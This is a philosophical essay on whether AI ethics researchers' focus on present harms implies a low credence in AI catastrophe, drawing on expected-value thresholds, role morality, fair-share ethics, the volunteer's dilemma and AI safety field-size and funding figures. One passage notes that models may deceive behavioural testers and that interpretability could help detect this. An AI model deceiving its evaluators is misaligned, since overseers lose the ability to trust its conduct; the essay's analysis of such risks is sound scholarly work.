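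The EA Forum entry *ITN framework* recommends judging problems by their importance, tractability and neglectedness when work on them has diminishing returns. It also mentions a more general version, proposed by the philosophers William MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder, that covers constant and increasing returns as well.

### The credence at which a maximizer would switch

Suppose a researcher wants to do as much expected good as possible, accepts the formula, and is certain that present harms are real, so that p is 1 for them. She should work on present harms as long as her credence in catastrophe is below a threshold, which is the product of four ratios:

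- the stakes of present harms divided by the stakes of catastrophe
- the tractability of present harms divided by the tractability of catastrophe
- her skill at work on present harms divided by her skill at work on catastrophe
- the number of people working on catastrophe divided by the number working on present harms

Suppose also that the two problems are equally tractable and she is ten times as good at work on present harms. Her threshold then depends on the stakes and the sizes of the two fields. All the figures are invented.

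| Badness of catastrophe, relative to present harms | Size of the field working on catastrophe, relative to the other field | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | Equal | 10% |
| 100 times | One tenth | 1% |
| 10,000 times | Equal | 0.1% |

In the first case, catastrophe is 100 times as bad as present harms, but her skill makes her ten times as effective at working on present harms, so she should switch only if her credence in the catastrophe is above 10 percent. If the field working on catastrophe is a tenth the size, one more person does ten times as much good there, and the threshold falls to 1 percent. In the third case, the stakes are 100 times higher than in the first, which lowers the threshold from 10 percent to 0.1 percent.

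The first two cases overstate present harms if the catastrophe is extinction. About eight billion people are alive, so if their deaths are only 100 times as bad as present harms from AI, those harms are as bad as 80 million deaths. A ratio of 100 better fits a comparison between a disaster that kills a million people and present harms as bad as 10,000 deaths. Even the third case, if it is about extinction, implies that present harms are as bad as 800,000 deaths.

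An observer who sees this researcher stay in AI ethics can infer at most that her credence is below her threshold. In the first case, her credence could be 9 percent, which would make her more worried than many people in the technology industry, or it could be one in a billion. The threshold also depends on the other terms. Lina Khan's reported credence of 15 percent is above the threshold in all three cases, so a maximizer who shared it would have left for work on catastrophe. But with the stakes and field sizes of the first case, an advantage of more than 15 to one would have kept such a person at the Federal Trade Commission. The head of an agency with legal powers over companies may well have had that advantage, since she would have lost those powers by leaving.

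An observer could infer Price and Connelly's one in ten million from a researcher's choice of work only by assuming much higher stakes. With equal fields, equal tractability and a tenfold skill advantage, catastrophe would have to be 100 million times as bad as present harms. Someone could defend that figure, but it is a value judgment the researcher might not share, and her publication list doesn't show whether she does.

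The number of people working on catastrophe affects the threshold as strongly as the stakes do. If ten times as many people worked on catastrophe as on AI ethics, the threshold in the first case would rise to 100 percent. A researcher who was certain of catastrophe would then do just as much good by staying in AI ethics, so we could infer nothing about her credence from her choice. This is the strongest support the formula can give the defense, and it depends entirely on what other people are doing.

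How we should interpret a bias researcher's choice of problem depends on how large she thinks the safety field is, but the good she does depends on its actual size, which she may easily get wrong. Weisberg (2010), in *New Approaches to the Division of Cognitive Labor*, notes that Kitcher's and Strevens's models require every scientist to know what every other scientist is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) reports an objection that he and Ryan Muldoon made in 2011, that real scientists know only part of the research around them, and different scientists know different parts. A bias researcher who seldom reads safety papers could believe that thousands of people work on catastrophe, or hardly anyone, and feel equally justified either way.

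### Very large stakes

Skill varies much less than the stakes can. A specialist may be ten or 100 times as useful in her own field as in another, but some people think extinction is vastly worse than any present harm, because it would also prevent the lives of all later generations. Suppose it is a trillion times as bad. With a tenfold skill advantage, equal tractability and fields of equal size, the threshold is one in 100 billion. Almost nobody could honestly claim a credence that low, so almost every maximizer in AI ethics ought to leave the field. If the stakes are this large, expertise might still determine which job a person should take within AI safety, but it could hardly justify staying out of AI safety altogether.

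A researcher can answer that work on catastrophe is much less tractable. Nobody can yet test a safety method on the systems that might cause extinction, but an auditor can check whether a company has fixed its hiring software. If work on catastrophe is 100 times less tractable, the threshold in the third case rises from 0.1 percent to 10 percent, so this answer is strong when the stakes are moderate.

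Expertise is less able to offset a factor of a trillion. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (Kwa 2022) argues that tractability usually varies by a factor of only 100 to 1,000 among the problems that people bother to analyze. Suppose one problem has a 10 percent chance of being solved when resources double. For a problem ten times less tractable, a 10 percent chance would take ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. Kwa thinks most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than that. Even if work on catastrophe were 1,000 times less tractable, the threshold in the trillionfold case would rise only to one in 100 million.

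The researcher could go further and say that safety research has zero tractability, which would make the size of the stakes irrelevant, but she would have to be remarkably sure of this. If she allows a 1 percent chance that safety research is as tractable as her own work, its expected tractability is a hundredth of hers, so the stakes still matter. She would have a better answer if she thought safety research was as likely to do harm as good, for instance by helping companies sell more powerful systems sooner. The possible harm could then cancel the possible benefit, however large both are. But that is a substantial claim about AI safety, unrelated to her expertise in bias.

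Retraining takes time and effort, and this influences what scientists choose to work on. *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape* (2023) compared what high-energy physicists worked on in 2000–2009 with what they worked on in 2015–2019, and found that they tended to move to research areas where they had little new material to learn.

However, the time needed to retrain is a weaker reason for staying when a researcher has a long career ahead. Suppose the researcher in the first case has 20 working years left. She could spend five of them retraining, achieving nothing in that time, and then be as good at work on catastrophe as she now is at work on bias. She would give up a quarter of her remaining output, but the tenfold difference in skill that justified staying would be gone. Her threshold would fall from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent. A defender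 who cites a tenfold advantage therefore has to explain why a few years of retraining couldn't reduce it.

Age is one possible explanation, because retraining would take someone five years from retirement the rest of her career. Timing is another, because a mid-career researcher who retrains misses the early years, when her work would have counted most. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) argues for working on existential risks early, other things being equal, partly because the risks may arrive soon and partly because more people will probably work on them later. If the field working on catastrophe doubled while she was studying, her threshold would be about 2.7 percent instead of 1.3. If she expected the dangerous period to end within five years, retraining would be pointless, and she would have to compare how useful her present skills are on each problem.

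She can also refuse to maximize expected good, as many moral views allow, and then none of these thresholds applies to her. An observer may still learn from her reason for refusing how likely she thinks catastrophe is. If she says that she won't plan her life around a one-in-a-billion chance, however bad the outcome would be, she reveals that her credence is tiny. Her credence remains unknown if she says instead that she owes something to the people whom AI is harming now.

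## What the defense must assume about other people's work

A bias researcher can defend her choice of work without mentioning anyone else's, by saying that she owes something to the people AI is harming now. If she adds that safety researchers are dealing with extinction, she is making the coverage assumption, which is the belief that other people or institutions deal adequately with catastrophic risk. Most versions of the division-of-labor defense require a different belief about other people, or none, so a critic can't refute the whole defense by showing that nobody is dealing adequately with catastrophic risk.

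### Explanations

The explanatory reading requires no assumptions about other people's work. If every AI safety laboratory closed tomorrow, a data-protection official might be alarmed, but her mandate would still explain why she handles complaints.

A researcher's belief that others are covering a problem can help explain why she doesn't work on it, even if the belief is false. Suppose a bias researcher thought about moving to AI safety in 2023, read that companies were hiring safety teams, and stayed in bias research because she decided that AI safety could do without her.

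If a researcher who works on present harms thinks that the safety teams will probably succeed, she must also think catastrophe unlikely, just as a passenger who trusts the airline's mechanics must think a crash unlikely. An observer who inferred a low credence in catastrophe from her choice of work would then be right, though wrong to suppose that she considers the technology harmless. So anyone who wants to argue that a focus on present harms reveals nothing about credence should avoid saying that other people will prevent the catastrophe. The safer claim is only that enough competent people are trying to prevent it, since they could still fail, just as a hospital can have all the oncologists it could use and still lose many patients.

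### Maximizing expected good

An AI ethics researcher who wants to do as much expected good as possible has to believe that her own work would add less good in AI safety than it does in AI ethics. She can be right about this even if the danger is great and the safety field is badly understaffed. Suppose that safety organizations need 500 engineers who can protect a model from theft, and have the money to pay them but can't find them. A discrimination lawyer couldn't fill any of those posts.

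For a maximizer, adequate coverage is neither necessary nor sufficient to justify her staying. To see why it isn't sufficient, suppose other people have reduced the chance of extinction to one in 10,000, and she considers that adequate. With eight billion people alive, that still means 800,000 expected deaths. If she could remove a hundredth of the remaining risk, she would save 8,000 lives in expectation, probably doing more good than she could by auditing hiring software.

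She does need to know roughly how many people work on each problem and which skills they lack. She can easily find out part of this by asking safety organizations what they would hire her to do. An offer from a well-run organization that had been trying to fill the post for a year would be strong evidence against her belief. A rejection would support it only slightly, since employers often turn down useful people.

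### "This is my job"

Most people don't choose their work by maximizing anything, and many would say that preventing catastrophe isn't their job. Legal philosophers have examined this kind of answer because lawyers do things for their clients that would be wrong for anyone else. In *Lawyers and Justice* (1988), David Luban proposed a test for such excuses. *Should a Good Lawyer Do the Right Thing?* (Wasserman 1990) explains and criticizes it. Under the test, a lawyer must justify the institution by the good it does and her role by the structure of the institution. She must then show that the role's obligations are essential to the role and that they require her act.

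Luban illustrated this with a logistics officer for the charity Oxfam, who needs trucks from a powerful local boss to take food to a starving village. She overhears the boss ordering a murder, and he tells her he will withhold the trucks if the victim is warned and escapes. Staying silent will get her the trucks, getting trucks is her job, the charity needs someone to do that job, and the food will save many lives. Together these reasons may outweigh what she owes the victim. They would not excuse an anthropologist who stayed silent because she needed the same boss's help with her research, since a gain in anthropological knowledge doesn't outweigh a life.

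An investigator at an equality body can justify examining a company's hiring software by the same steps: her duties require it, those duties are essential to her role, the body needs investigators, and it does good by reducing discrimination. None of these steps involves catastrophic risk, so a lack of safety researchers doesn't seem to undermine her justification.

Some roles lose their justification when other people leave theirs. Luban thought that a criminal defense lawyer may fight single-mindedly for her client because the state is so much stronger than the accused. If prosecutors stopped coming to court, the same zeal would free dangerous people without correcting any imbalance. The equality investigator's work depends much less on what others do. Her findings this year help this year's job applicants, even if nobody is testing whether models can help make nerve agents. Whoever should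 have done that testing can be criticized for the failure, but it doesn't make her investigation pointless.

Campaigners are sometimes more like defense lawyers. The trade unions and campaign groups who wrote to Rishi Sunak in 2023 objected to his government's attention to "remote" risks. Arguing one side of a case does little harm as long as capable people are arguing the other. If those people stopped, the same letter would help leave ministers with no advice on catastrophe. A campaigner who justifies such a letter as part of her job therefore has to believe that someone competent is arguing the other side.

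Wasserman's main objection to Luban, that a single act rarely affects the good an institution does, also creates a difficulty for the investigator. In the Lake Pleasant case, a man charged with one murder told his lawyers about two more victims, and they kept his secret while the families went on hoping to find their children alive. Luban defended their silence because criminal defense depends on confidentiality. Wasserman replied that the lawyers might have tipped off the authorities without damaging clients' trust more widely. Similarly, enforcement of discrimination law would survive if one investigator left. As Wasserman reads him, Luban wants people to weigh what each act adds to the good of the institution against the harm it may do. An investigator who chose her career this way would have to estimate what she could achieve elsewhere, so she would need the maximizer's belief about marginal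 value after all.

She could refuse to weigh anything and treat the duties of her job as final. Luban called this attitude "my station and its duties", a phrase from the philosopher F. H. Bradley. It requires no belief about other people, but Luban thought only a moral prig or a monster could keep to it whatever the consequences. Suppose the investigator finds working instructions for a nerve agent while testing a chatbot for bias. Reporting them would take one email, and "I only do bias" would be a terrible reason not to send it. It would be a much better reason not to spend her whole career on nerve agents, since she would have to give up a great deal and the people she now helps would lose something too.

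### Doing a fair share

A researcher might accept that the world is doing far too little about catastrophic risk and still deny that she must make up the difference. In *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory* (2000), the philosopher Liam Murphy defended the principle she needs, which he called the compliance condition. As *Give Till It Hurts?* quotes it, a principle of beneficence shouldn't demand more of a person when she expects others to do less, so she owes what she would owe if everyone did their part.

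Horton (2011), in *Fairness and Fair Shares*, applies this to two passersby, Jane and John, who come upon two drowning children. Each could save one with little sacrifice. Jane saves one, and John refuses to save the other. Murphy accepts that Jane is then not required to save the second child, although most people find this very hard to believe.

If Murphy is right, a bias researcher who has done her share doesn't have to ask whether other people are covering catastrophic risk, though she does have to know what her share is. Suppose preventing an AI catastrophe would take two hours a week from everyone who works on AI, if they all helped. A bias researcher who gave it no time would then have failed to do her share, whatever her colleagues did. She can avoid this conclusion by counting all good causes together, so that her work on bias makes up for the two hours.

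Counting them together fits Murphy's view, which is about doing good in general, but it makes marginal value relevant again. In *The demands of beneficence*, Murphy (1993) proposes a principle that limits how much a person must do, but she must still do as much good as she can within that limit. If a safety organization offered the researcher a job with the same pay and hours, taking it might demand no more of her than she already gives. She would then have to work out in which job she would do more good.

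In *Taking up the slack?*, Miller (2013) asks when justice requires people to do more than their own share because others have failed to do theirs. Miller assumes that people have already divided the task fairly, so that everyone knows what they have to do. Countries can do this with fishing quotas or emissions targets, but nobody has divided the work of preventing AI catastrophes among researchers. In an earlier discussion of climate change, Miller (2008) wrote that when a duty falls on humanity as a whole and nobody divides it up, each person can pass the responsibility to someone else. Until someone divides up the work on AI, a researcher who says "I have done my share" is hard to distinguish from one who is passing the responsibility on.

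Many philosophers think Jane has to save the second child. Horton agrees with her that the demand is unfair, but he thinks how much the unfairness matters depends on how much she would have to sacrifice to give the extra help. When the sacrifice is trivial and a life is at stake, the unfairness hardly matters. By the same reasoning, a bias researcher might be obliged to spend an afternoon checking the statistics in a safety test that nobody else would check, without being obliged to change careers.

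Finley (2023), in *Slack Taking and Burden Dumping*, blames John instead of the principle. By refusing to help, John wrongs both the child he should have saved and Jane, who has to do his work. Finley is inclined to agree with the philosopher Anja Karnein that this unfairness doesn't reduce Jane's duty. What John owes Jane, perhaps including compensation, is a separate question from what she owes the child.

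Someone might add that people who share a duty are also responsible for making sure everyone fulfills it. Owen (2018), in *‘Taking up the Slack’ in the Context of Refugee Protection*, imagines a community that keeps five equally able lifeguards at a swimming spot. It could punish those who shirk but chooses not to. When 30 children are drowning, three of the lifeguards rescue four each instead of their fair share of six, declare that they have done enough and go home. Owen thinks justice requires the two who stay to rescue nine each, as long as they can do so without unreasonable risk to their own lives. If they stopped at six, six children would drown because of a failure the community had allowed.

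Miller's position, as Owen sets it out for states that protect refugees, puts the main responsibility on those who didn't do their part. States that have taken in their fair share have no further duty of justice, but they may have a humanitarian duty to take in more if the burden is reasonable. Others may legitimately enforce a duty of justice but not a humanitarian one. Stemplowska and Owen hold instead that people can have an enforceable duty to take up the slack, a position Stemplowska calls the "responsive view" in *Coercing Compliers to Do More Than One's Fair Share*.

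The dispute over whether the duty to help is enforceable matters less to a bias researcher than it seems to, because nobody is proposing to force her into AI safety. On either view, she might owe some help if the need were great and the burden on her reasonable. The dispute matters more to taxpayers, since a government could make them fund safety research that AI companies had neglected.

Owen's argument also fits her less well than it fits his lifeguards, because they belong to a community that could have made the others stay, while she can't make AI companies test their models. Owen's critic Matthias Hoesch raised a similar doubt about states, since most of them don't do their share and they hardly form a community that could enforce anything. Owen grants that this is a reasonable objection to coercing the states that have done their share, but maintains that those states still have a duty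 to help.

A drowning child is also a poor model for a danger to the whole world. *Stepping in for the Polluters?: Climate Justice under Partial Compliance* (2011) describes a closer case, in which some countries cut their emissions and others don't. It argues that the first group has a reason to make up the shortfall because climate change is associated with violations of human rights. Other reasons could outweigh this one.

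If a researcher has a duty to make up for work that others fail to do, she has to know what other people are doing. If they are covering catastrophic risk, this duty doesn't require her to work on it. If they aren't, she needs to show that helping would be too great a burden or achieve too little.

A researcher's claim that she would achieve too little is a weaker excuse than it looks. Finley describes a poisoned man who needs an antidote made of two ingredients. Smith has one and refuses to give it up. Jones has the other, offers it at once and begs Smith to do the same. The man dies, and only Smith is to blame. If neither had offered anything, both would have been to blame, although neither could have saved him alone. So a researcher who thinks a safety project needs 20 people to achieve anything may be right not to join it by herself, but she should be willing to join if the others would.

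Finley also discusses the philosopher L. J. Cohen's worry that people will be tempted to shirk if they know that someone more conscientious will do their work. Finley answers that people who shirk are still in the wrong, but has no reply if Cohen's point is purely psychological. An AI company, for example, might employ fewer people to look for dangers in its models if it expected university researchers to find them for free.

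### Choosing among good causes

Many people think that we must do some good but may choose which good to do. Finley's examples are working at a homeless shelter, donating to Oxfam and digging wells. Someone who chooses to dig wells need not assume that the shelters have enough volunteers, since good causes are nearly always short of help and people choose among them anyway. An AI ethicist who appeals to this freedom likewise doesn't need to assume that enough people are working on other problems. Most people probably choose their work more by preference than by calculation.

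The freedom to choose which cause to help is greatest when the causes are about equally important. Finley supposes that Italy is rescuing migrants at sea and Bulgaria is rescuing them at a land border, and stipulates that the two efforts are equal in all relevant respects. If France does its fair share for Bulgaria, Italy has no complaint against it. Someone who thinks extinction is vastly worse than any present harm would deny that AI ethics and AI safety are equal in this way.

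Emergencies limit the freedom further. Schroeder (2013) contrasts two familiar cases. In one, you pass a child drowning in a shallow pond and could save the child at no risk, but you would ruin a $250 suit. In the other, a $250 check would give lasting relief to one of many people starving on the other side of the world. Most of us think that supporting other causes can justify not writing that particular check, but can't justify leaving the child in the pond.

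For most bias researchers, catastrophic risk is more like the distant famine than the pond. At the pond, a particular child is about to die, you are sure you can save the child, and no one else is there. An AI catastrophe may never happen, a bias researcher who switched to preventing one might make no difference, and many other people could help instead. The nerve-agent instructions on the investigator's screen are more like the pond, so she has to report them whatever cause she prefers to work on.

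Between these two cases, the freedom to choose a cause weakens gradually. In early 2020 many hospitals moved specialists, including cardiologists, to wards for COVID-19 patients. They knew less about infectious diseases than the doctors who usually ran those wards, but there weren't enough of those doctors. If a bias researcher thought there was an even chance of catastrophe within three years and that she could noticeably reduce it, she could hardly say that she preferred other causes. A person who claims the freedom to choose therefore has to believe either that there is no such emergency or that she would be little use in it. If her reason is that there is no emergency, she must think catastrophe is unlikely in the near future.

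### Reducing catastrophic risk by working on present harms

A researcher might also argue that her work on present harms makes catastrophe less likely, so she is helping to cover the risk herself. The neuroscientist Blake Richards, the Google executive Blaise Agüera y Arcas and two colleagues made this kind of argument in Noema magazine after the extinction statement of May 2023. Their essay, *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, argues that any path to extinction by a rogue AI has "checkpoints" where people could notice the danger and intervene. To do without humans, an AI would need fully automated mines, shipping, power plants and chip factories. To kill them directly, it would need control of weapons of mass destruction. It might instead manipulate people into building these things, but Richards and his colleagues think the obvious protection is to fight the manipulation that scammers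 already use AI for.

Their argument doesn't rest on division of labor alone, because they also call extinction by rogue AI "extremely unlikely". A reader who thinks it more likely could still accept the checkpoints, but would have to believe that someone is watching them and could stop what they saw. A person who audits hiring software isn't monitoring chip factories, so she would need to believe that others will see a catastrophe coming, rather than that others are working on it.

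Some dangers might also bypass the checkpoints. A small group that used a model to design a pathogen wouldn't need an automated economy or a government weapons program. Richards and his co-authors accept that misuse of AI could kill millions, but their checkpoints are mostly obstacles to a rogue superintelligence. And training employees to recognize phishing emails may be little help against a system more persuasive than any human scammer.

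They also argue that making extinction a priority could impair work on known harms, because attention, money and legislative time are limited, while "the converse is not true". But the same limits mean that an hour parliament spends on biased software can't be spent on preventing catastrophe. The asymmetry they claim holds only to the extent that work on biased software also prevents catastrophes.

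Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, gives a fuller account of how it might. She contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, a sudden event typically caused by a superintelligent system, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until it can't survive a further shock. In her example, set in 2040, deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible, surveillance has destroyed trust, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets collapse, riots break out, governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

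If a catastrophe could happen like this, people who work on surveillance or disinformation are already working on catastrophic risk. But Kasirzadeh's scenario is a thought experiment, and she doesn't estimate its probability. She considers the objection that earlier civilizations collapsed without humanity dying out, and replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. Interconnection is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but a weaker reason to think that nobody would recover, since most economies recovered from the pandemic within a few years.

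The account also helps some AI ethics researchers more than others. Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications, and she chose ones that could affect whole systems. Her scenario includes discriminatory profiling, but an unfair hiring program is hard to connect to the failure of a continent's electricity supply. Even a researcher who studies a more relevant risk would see only part of the danger. Kasirzadeh recommends a network of bodies that each monitor one sector and share their findings, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. One body's warnings are of limited use unless someone else combines them with the rest.

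A decisive catastrophe would still need separate work. In Kasirzadeh's account, a superintelligent system uses its computing power to acquire more, and nothing in the surrounding society naturally holds it back. She calls for centralized controls similar to those on nuclear weapons, and for research on both kinds of catastrophe. So a researcher who says that her work on disinformation prevents an accumulative catastrophe still has to explain why she doesn't work on the decisive kind. She could say that it is very unlikely, which would reveal her credence, or that other people are dealing with it, which is the coverage assumption applied to part of the risk. Otherwise she needs one of the other versions of the defense.

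Researchers can most convincingly claim to reduce both kinds of harm when they work on methods that both fields use. Harding and Kirk-Giannini give the example of interpretability, the study of how a model turns its inputs into outputs. Testers who only watch a model's behavior may miss that it is deceiving them, or that it discriminates in ways that depend on how it reaches its decisions. Better interpretability methods could help with both problems, and are much more likely to do so than an audit of a single finished product.

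### Believing, relying and never asking

Only the simplest version of the defense needs the full coverage assumption. In that version, a researcher says that other people are taking care of catastrophic risk, as a cardiologist might say that oncologists take care of cancer.

A bias researcher who defends her choice of topic by saying that others are covering catastrophic risk has to predict that AI companies or someone else will prevent a catastrophe. This prediction is easy to confuse with a claim about duty. Finley observes that "expect" can mean either that people ought to do something or that they probably will. The researcher can reasonably expect companies to prevent their own products from causing a catastrophe, in the sense that they ought to, but that duty is no reason to think that the risk is under control.

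Someone who has formed a belief about coverage can usually say who is doing the work, as Peter Kyle did for bias in Britain. More often, people rely on others without checking, as most of us do when we drink tap water. That is reasonable because somebody has the job of testing the water, and if they fail, people soon fall ill and complain. But a gap in work on AI catastrophe could go unnoticed until it was too late to fill. So a researcher who relies on others to prevent catastrophe, without checking, has much weaker grounds than someone drinking tap water, even if she turns out to be right.

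A researcher may also never have considered who works on catastrophic risk, perhaps because she has never thought much about catastrophe. Her training and grants may fully explain her work, and it would be a mistake to attribute to her the coverage assumption or a considered low credence in catastrophe. She may be in the job where she does the most good, but she couldn't give that as her reason for choosing it.

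Asking such a person whether other people have the risk covered may only prompt her to make up an answer. A more informative question would be what she would do if she learned that hardly anyone was working on it. If she was relying on others, she should see the news as a reason to reconsider her plans. If she was relying on her role or on having done her fair share, she might find the news frightening and still see no reason to change jobs.

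| Version of the defense | What she must believe about other people | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Her mandate or expertise explains her focus | Nothing | Evidence that she would have chosen other work if her credence in catastrophe had been higher |
| Other people have the risk covered | They deal adequately with catastrophic risk | A serious gap in their work |
| She does the most expected good where she is | They have left no work on catastrophe in which she would do more good | A job in AI safety in which she would do more good |
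| Her job requires it, after weighing the consequences | The same as for a maximizer; if she campaigns against attention to catastrophe, also that someone competent argues the other side | Evidence that she would do more good by leaving, or that nobody is arguing the other side |
| Her job requires it, whatever the consequences | Nothing | A case in which keeping to her job would plainly be wrong |
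| She has done her fair share and needn't take up the slack | What everyone's share would be if all helped, and where she would do the most good within hers | Proof that her own share is larger than she thinks, or a sound argument that she must take up the slack |
| She accepts a duty to take up the slack but has no more to do | They are doing their part, or what they have left undone would cost her too much to take on | A gap that she could help to fill at a reasonable cost |
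| She may choose among good causes | They don't need her in particular for an emergency | An emergency in which she could make a real difference |
| Her work on present harms also prevents catastrophe | Someone will act on the warning signs and deal with dangers that her work doesn't affect | A likely route to catastrophe that neither she nor anyone else is guarding |

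## Whether others do cover catastrophic risk

Some versions of the division-of-labor defense hold only if other people are dealing with catastrophic risk. They may not be, even if none of them is lazy or foolish, because each may be waiting for someone else to act.

### The volunteer's dilemma

Diekmann's *Volunteer's Dilemma* (1985) models this problem as a game. Each of N people receives a benefit b if at least one of them gives up something worth c, which is less than b. Suppose a street loses power, and the electricity company will restore it if one resident spends ten minutes on the phone. Each resident would rather call than sit in the dark, but would prefer that a neighbor call.

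If the residents can't talk to each other and all reason alike, each will call with the same probability. Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I’ll do it*, derives it from the choice facing one resident. If she calls, she is sure of b − c. If she waits, she gets b unless all the others wait too. The two choices are equally good when the chance that all the others wait is exactly c/b. If that chance were higher, everyone would call, and if it were lower, nobody would. So each resident waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(N−1)), and the chance that nobody calls is

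(c/b)^(N/(N−1))

If the cost is a fifth of the benefit, the chances are as follows.

| Residents | Chance that a given resident calls | Chance that nobody calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 20% |

The chance that all of a resident's neighbors wait is 20 percent, regardless of how many neighbors she has. But in a larger group she is more likely to wait as well, so the chance that the street stays dark rises from 4 percent toward 20 percent, even though no resident has made a mistake.

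According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments tend to confirm that each person volunteers less often in a larger group, but not that larger groups more often end up without a volunteer. In *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) even found that larger groups were more likely to get a volunteer. They explain this by assuming that people's choices are partly random. If everyone occasionally volunteers on impulse, a large enough group will nearly always include someone who does.

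In the largest groups that Kopányi-Peuker studied, waste was a bigger problem than inaction. She offered 92 people 10 euros each if at least one of them gave up 8 euros. In theory, each should have volunteered with a probability of about a quarter of 1 percent, leaving a four-in-five chance that nobody would. But 18 percent volunteered, so about 17 people gave up 8 euros when one would have been enough. With the same payoffs, only 41 percent of groups of three had a volunteer.

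Preventing an AI catastrophe differs from phoning the electricity company in several ways. Safety researchers publish papers and funders announce grants, so anyone can check whether others are acting. Diekmann found that the game has a definite rational answer only if the players can talk freely, and researchers can. No safety researcher can remove the danger alone, and even the thousandth may reduce it further. Many researchers are also well paid, so they aren't sacrificing much. It's therefore unlikely that nobody will volunteer, but there could still be too few volunteers, or too many doing the same thing.

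The game best describes cases where outsiders can't see the work. A university researcher may assume that a company has tested whether its new model can help someone make nerve agents. The company may run only a quick test because it expects a government institute to run a thorough one, and the institute may not get access to the model in time.

### People, papers and money

About 1,100 people worked full-time on AI safety in 2025, according to an estimate based on organizations' staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on subjects such as policy, governance and advocacy. The same author estimated 400 for 2022. The 2025 figure may well be too low, since each update had raised the counts for earlier years, and one reader inferred from this that the true number was 50 to 100 percent higher. Even 2,200 people, the top of that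 range, would be a small field for a problem of this kind, given that Britain alone had about 690,900 full-time green jobs in 2023.

Funding has grown much faster than staff. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) gave about $566 million in 2025 and expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, though these totals count some money twice because some funders give through others. More than half of the 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose main donors are Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of Coefficient's AI safety grantmaking reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical safety, security and building up the field, and will likely commit more than $1 billion in 2026. One grant of $160 million went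 to Resolution, a new organization that researches alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend.

A field that gets half its money from one funder is vulnerable to that funder's mistakes. Manifund attributes the next largest sum, an estimated $250 million, to the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. By November 1 the foundation hadn't published a list of the grants. Its program also covers AI's effects on young people, so some of the money may go to present harms.

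The 13 funders have about 140 full-time staff for AI safety, so each staff member would have to give away some $13 million in 2026. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post by a Coefficient Giving grantmaker, reports that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but that too few people can find and check the projects. A post by Coefficient Giving also reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. Both posts were meant to recruit people, which was a reason to stress the shortage.

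But other people in the field agree about the shortage. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a private meeting for leaders in work on existential risk, answered a survey before the event. In memos for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that AI safety was short of talent rather than money. They were not a neutral group, because the organizers had invited people who already took the danger seriously. One critic thought the invitees represented only about 30 percent of thinking about existential risk and AI safety.

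The survey also asked respondents to choose up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy, policy and governance, and corporate advocacy were among the most popular answers. Only 15 percent chose technical safety research, which came tenth of 14. These results count against an AI ethics researcher's claim that her skills would be of no use in AI safety. A bias researcher who can't program might still know how to draft a statute or persuade a company to change a product. One respondent particularly wanted experienced people who could found and lead organizations, and some people in AI ethics have that experience.

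Safety's share of AI research has also risen. One project used a language model to classify, by title and abstract, the 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS). The model classified 0.3 percent of the 2019 papers as AI safety, compared with 8.3 percent of the 2026 papers, which did not yet include NeurIPS. The second figure probably overstates how much research is about catastrophe, because the category includes general work on making models harder to fool and the project did not score each paper's relevance to existential risk. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text could be obtained, only 150 had a confirmed link to an organization or funder on the project's list of those working on safety.

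The papers also cluster by subject. Of the 2,328 safety papers from all years, 657 were about interpretability. Only nine were about control (keeping an AI system from doing damage even if it is trying to), and three were about biological risk. This looks a little like Kopányi-Peuker's 17 volunteers, but conference papers are an incomplete record of the work. Safety researchers publish much of it as reports or blog posts, and some who study biological weapons have good reason not to publish their results.

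There seems to be no similar estimate of how many people work in AI ethics, and no total for the field's funding. The closest funding figure comes from the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025), which announced a joint commitment by ten American foundations. They promised $500 million over five years, or $100 million a year, but for causes that include the arts, education and security as well as work and democracy. The first grants came to just over $18 million, according to Granted AI's *Ten Foundations, $500 Million, One Pooled Fund* (2026).

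On these figures, AI safety receives about 18 times as much philanthropic money a year, but that comparison leaves out most of what supports AI ethics. Universities employ many bias researchers, and governments fund the equality bodies and data-protection authorities. With all those salaries included, AI ethics might be the larger field. Getting this wrong could badly mislead a researcher who wants to do as much good as possible. If she thinks AI safety is ten times larger than AI ethics when it is ten times smaller, her threshold for switching to AI safety will be 100 times too high.

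### Whom experts hold responsible

Counts of researchers and grants leave out the organizations with the most power over AI. Between September and November 2025, a team from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about 24 risks, ranging from discrimination to weapons. The experts answered the same questions in three rounds, seeing the group's answers and anonymous reasons before each new round (the Delphi method).

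The team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, defines responsibility by three components:

- obligation, or how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk
- capability, or how far it has the necessary skills and resources
- causal influence, or how far it contributes to the harm

For nearly all the risks, the experts gave high responsibility ratings to developers of general-purpose models and to governance actors, the study's term for governments, regulators and standards bodies. They considered AI users and the general public the most vulnerable but much less responsible.

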